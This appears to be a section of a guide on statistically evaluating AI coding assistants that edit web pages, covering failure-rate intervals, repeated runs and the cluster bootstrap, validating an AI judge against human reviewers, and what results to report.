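An assistant can also complete a run without failures and still have a substantial failure rate. If it breaks something in 10% of edits, the chance of no breakage in 30 independent edits is $0.9^{30} \approx 4\%$. Thirty edits without breakage therefore rule out a breakage rate well above 10%, but not one slightly below it. As a rule of thumb, after $n$ trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about $3/n$.

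A team can compare two assistants by giving both the same requests and counting those on which only one succeeds. Suppose assistant A succeeds on 45 of 50 requests and assistant B on 41. If A alone succeeds on six requests and B alone on two, their results differ on only eight requests. Two equally good assistants would split eight such requests at least this unevenly about 29% of the time, so the result doesn't justify switching.

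### Repeated runs of the same request

Running each request several times shows how consistent the assistant is, but the extra runs are not new requests. Imagine ten requests with five attempts at each, where 45 of the 50 attempts succeed. Very different assistants could produce that result:

| Assistant | Average success | At least one of five attempts succeeds | All five attempts succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
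| Always succeeds on nine requests, never on the tenth | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Succeeds 90% of the time on every request | 90% | over 99.9% | 59% |

One successful attempt is enough if someone tests every attempt and keeps a good one, but every attempt has to succeed if the shop's owner needs the assistant to work without supervision. Trying again helps with the second assistant, but the first will never complete the tenth request, however many times it tries.

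With the first assistant, the 40 extra attempts added almost no information about other requests. The team has effectively seen nine successes in ten, which gives a Wilson interval of about 60% to 98%. Treating all 50 attempts as independent would give 79% to 96%, which is far too narrow.

Most real results lie between these two cases. A cluster bootstrap can produce an interval that accounts for the repeated attempts. A computer draws ten requests at random from the ten tested, allowing repeats, and keeps all five attempts for each one drawn. It then calculates the success rate, repeats this about 2,000 times, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the rates.

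*Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), which tests how models play strategic games, used this method. For individual models, its intervals were typically 4.1 times as wide as Wilson intervals that treated all the trials as independent. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found that ignoring groups of related questions can make the standard error more than three times too small. Neither figure comes from code editing, so the correction for a team's own requests could be smaller or larger. With only ten requests, even the bootstrap is likely to give too narrow a range. A team that can do 50 runs and wants to know the assistant's general success rate should therefore test 50 requests once each.

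### Checking a model used as judge

Some requests, such as "make the page look more modern", are hard to test with a script. A team can ask an AI model to judge the resulting edits, but it needs to compare the model's verdicts with people's before relying on them. The people should not see the model's verdict or know which assistant made the edit.

The sample for this comparison should contain many bad edits as well as good ones. If 95% of the edits are good, a judge that accepts every edit will agree with people 95% of the time. Real failures are the best source of bad edits, and the wrong solutions written to test the checks can supplement them.

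People don't always agree with each other either, and the judge can't be expected to match all of them. When Zhang and colleagues tested their own reviewers, they deliberately included many faulty examples. Two people each reviewed the same 100 examples and agreed on 86. One accepted 48 and the other 60, so they would have agreed on about 49.6% by chance. Cohen's kappa measures how far the agreement exceeds chance, on a scale where 1 is perfect:

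$$\kappa = \frac{0.86 - 0.496}{1 - 0.496} \approx 0.72.$$

If two people on the team agree much less than this, the team should make its instructions clearer before it blames the judge.

A single agreement figure also doesn't show which kind of mistake the judge makes. In the screenshot experiment, Llama reported most of the harmless changes, while Qwen missed a third of the real ones. The team should therefore measure both how often the judge accepts good edits and how often it accepts bad ones.

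With both rates, the team can correct the judge's result. Suppose it accepts 49 of 50 good edits (98%) and 15 of 50 bad ones (30%). If it then accepts 90% of the assistant's edits, the share that is really good is about

$$\frac{0.90 - 0.30}{0.98 - 0.30} \approx 88\%.$$

This correction assumes the judge makes the same kinds of mistakes on the assistant's edits as on the sample. It is also approximate, because 15 out of 50 is compatible with a true rate from 19% to 44%. The team should repeat the comparison whenever it changes the judge model or its instructions.

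### What to report

A success rate is of little use if nobody can tell which assistant produced it. The entries in this example are invented:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Model and version | Model X, version released on 3 November |
| Harness and version | Agent Y 2.4, with a browser tool |
| Effort setting | High |
| Requests and attempts | 50 requests on 12 pages, one attempt each |
| Everything passed | 45 of 50 (95% interval 79% to 96%) |
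| New behaviour passed | 47 of 50 |
| Preservation passed | 48 of 50 |
| Silent misses | 4 of 50 |
| Size of change | Median of 14 lines, against 9 in the correct solutions |
| Cost | $20 in total, or $0.44 per successful request |

The team needs to record both the harness and the effort setting (how much a model reasons before it answers) because either can change the result and the cost.

A team that reports new behaviour and preservation separately can see what kind of supervision its assistant needs. In this example, the assistant left three requests unfinished and broke existing features in two others. If another assistant also completed 45 requests but broke existing features in all five failures, its users would need to check the rest of the page more carefully. Any check that combines new and old features, such as sorting during a search, should count as new behaviour, because it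 could not have passed before the edit.

The size of the change is a rough sign of over-editing. Comparing line counts is enough for most teams, although excess edit distance is more precise. The cost per success should include failed attempts, so the example divides the full $20 by the 45 successes.

When the model or harness changes, the team can rerun the same requests and compare the results. It should also add recent requests from time to time, since the old ones will gradually stop resembling its current work.
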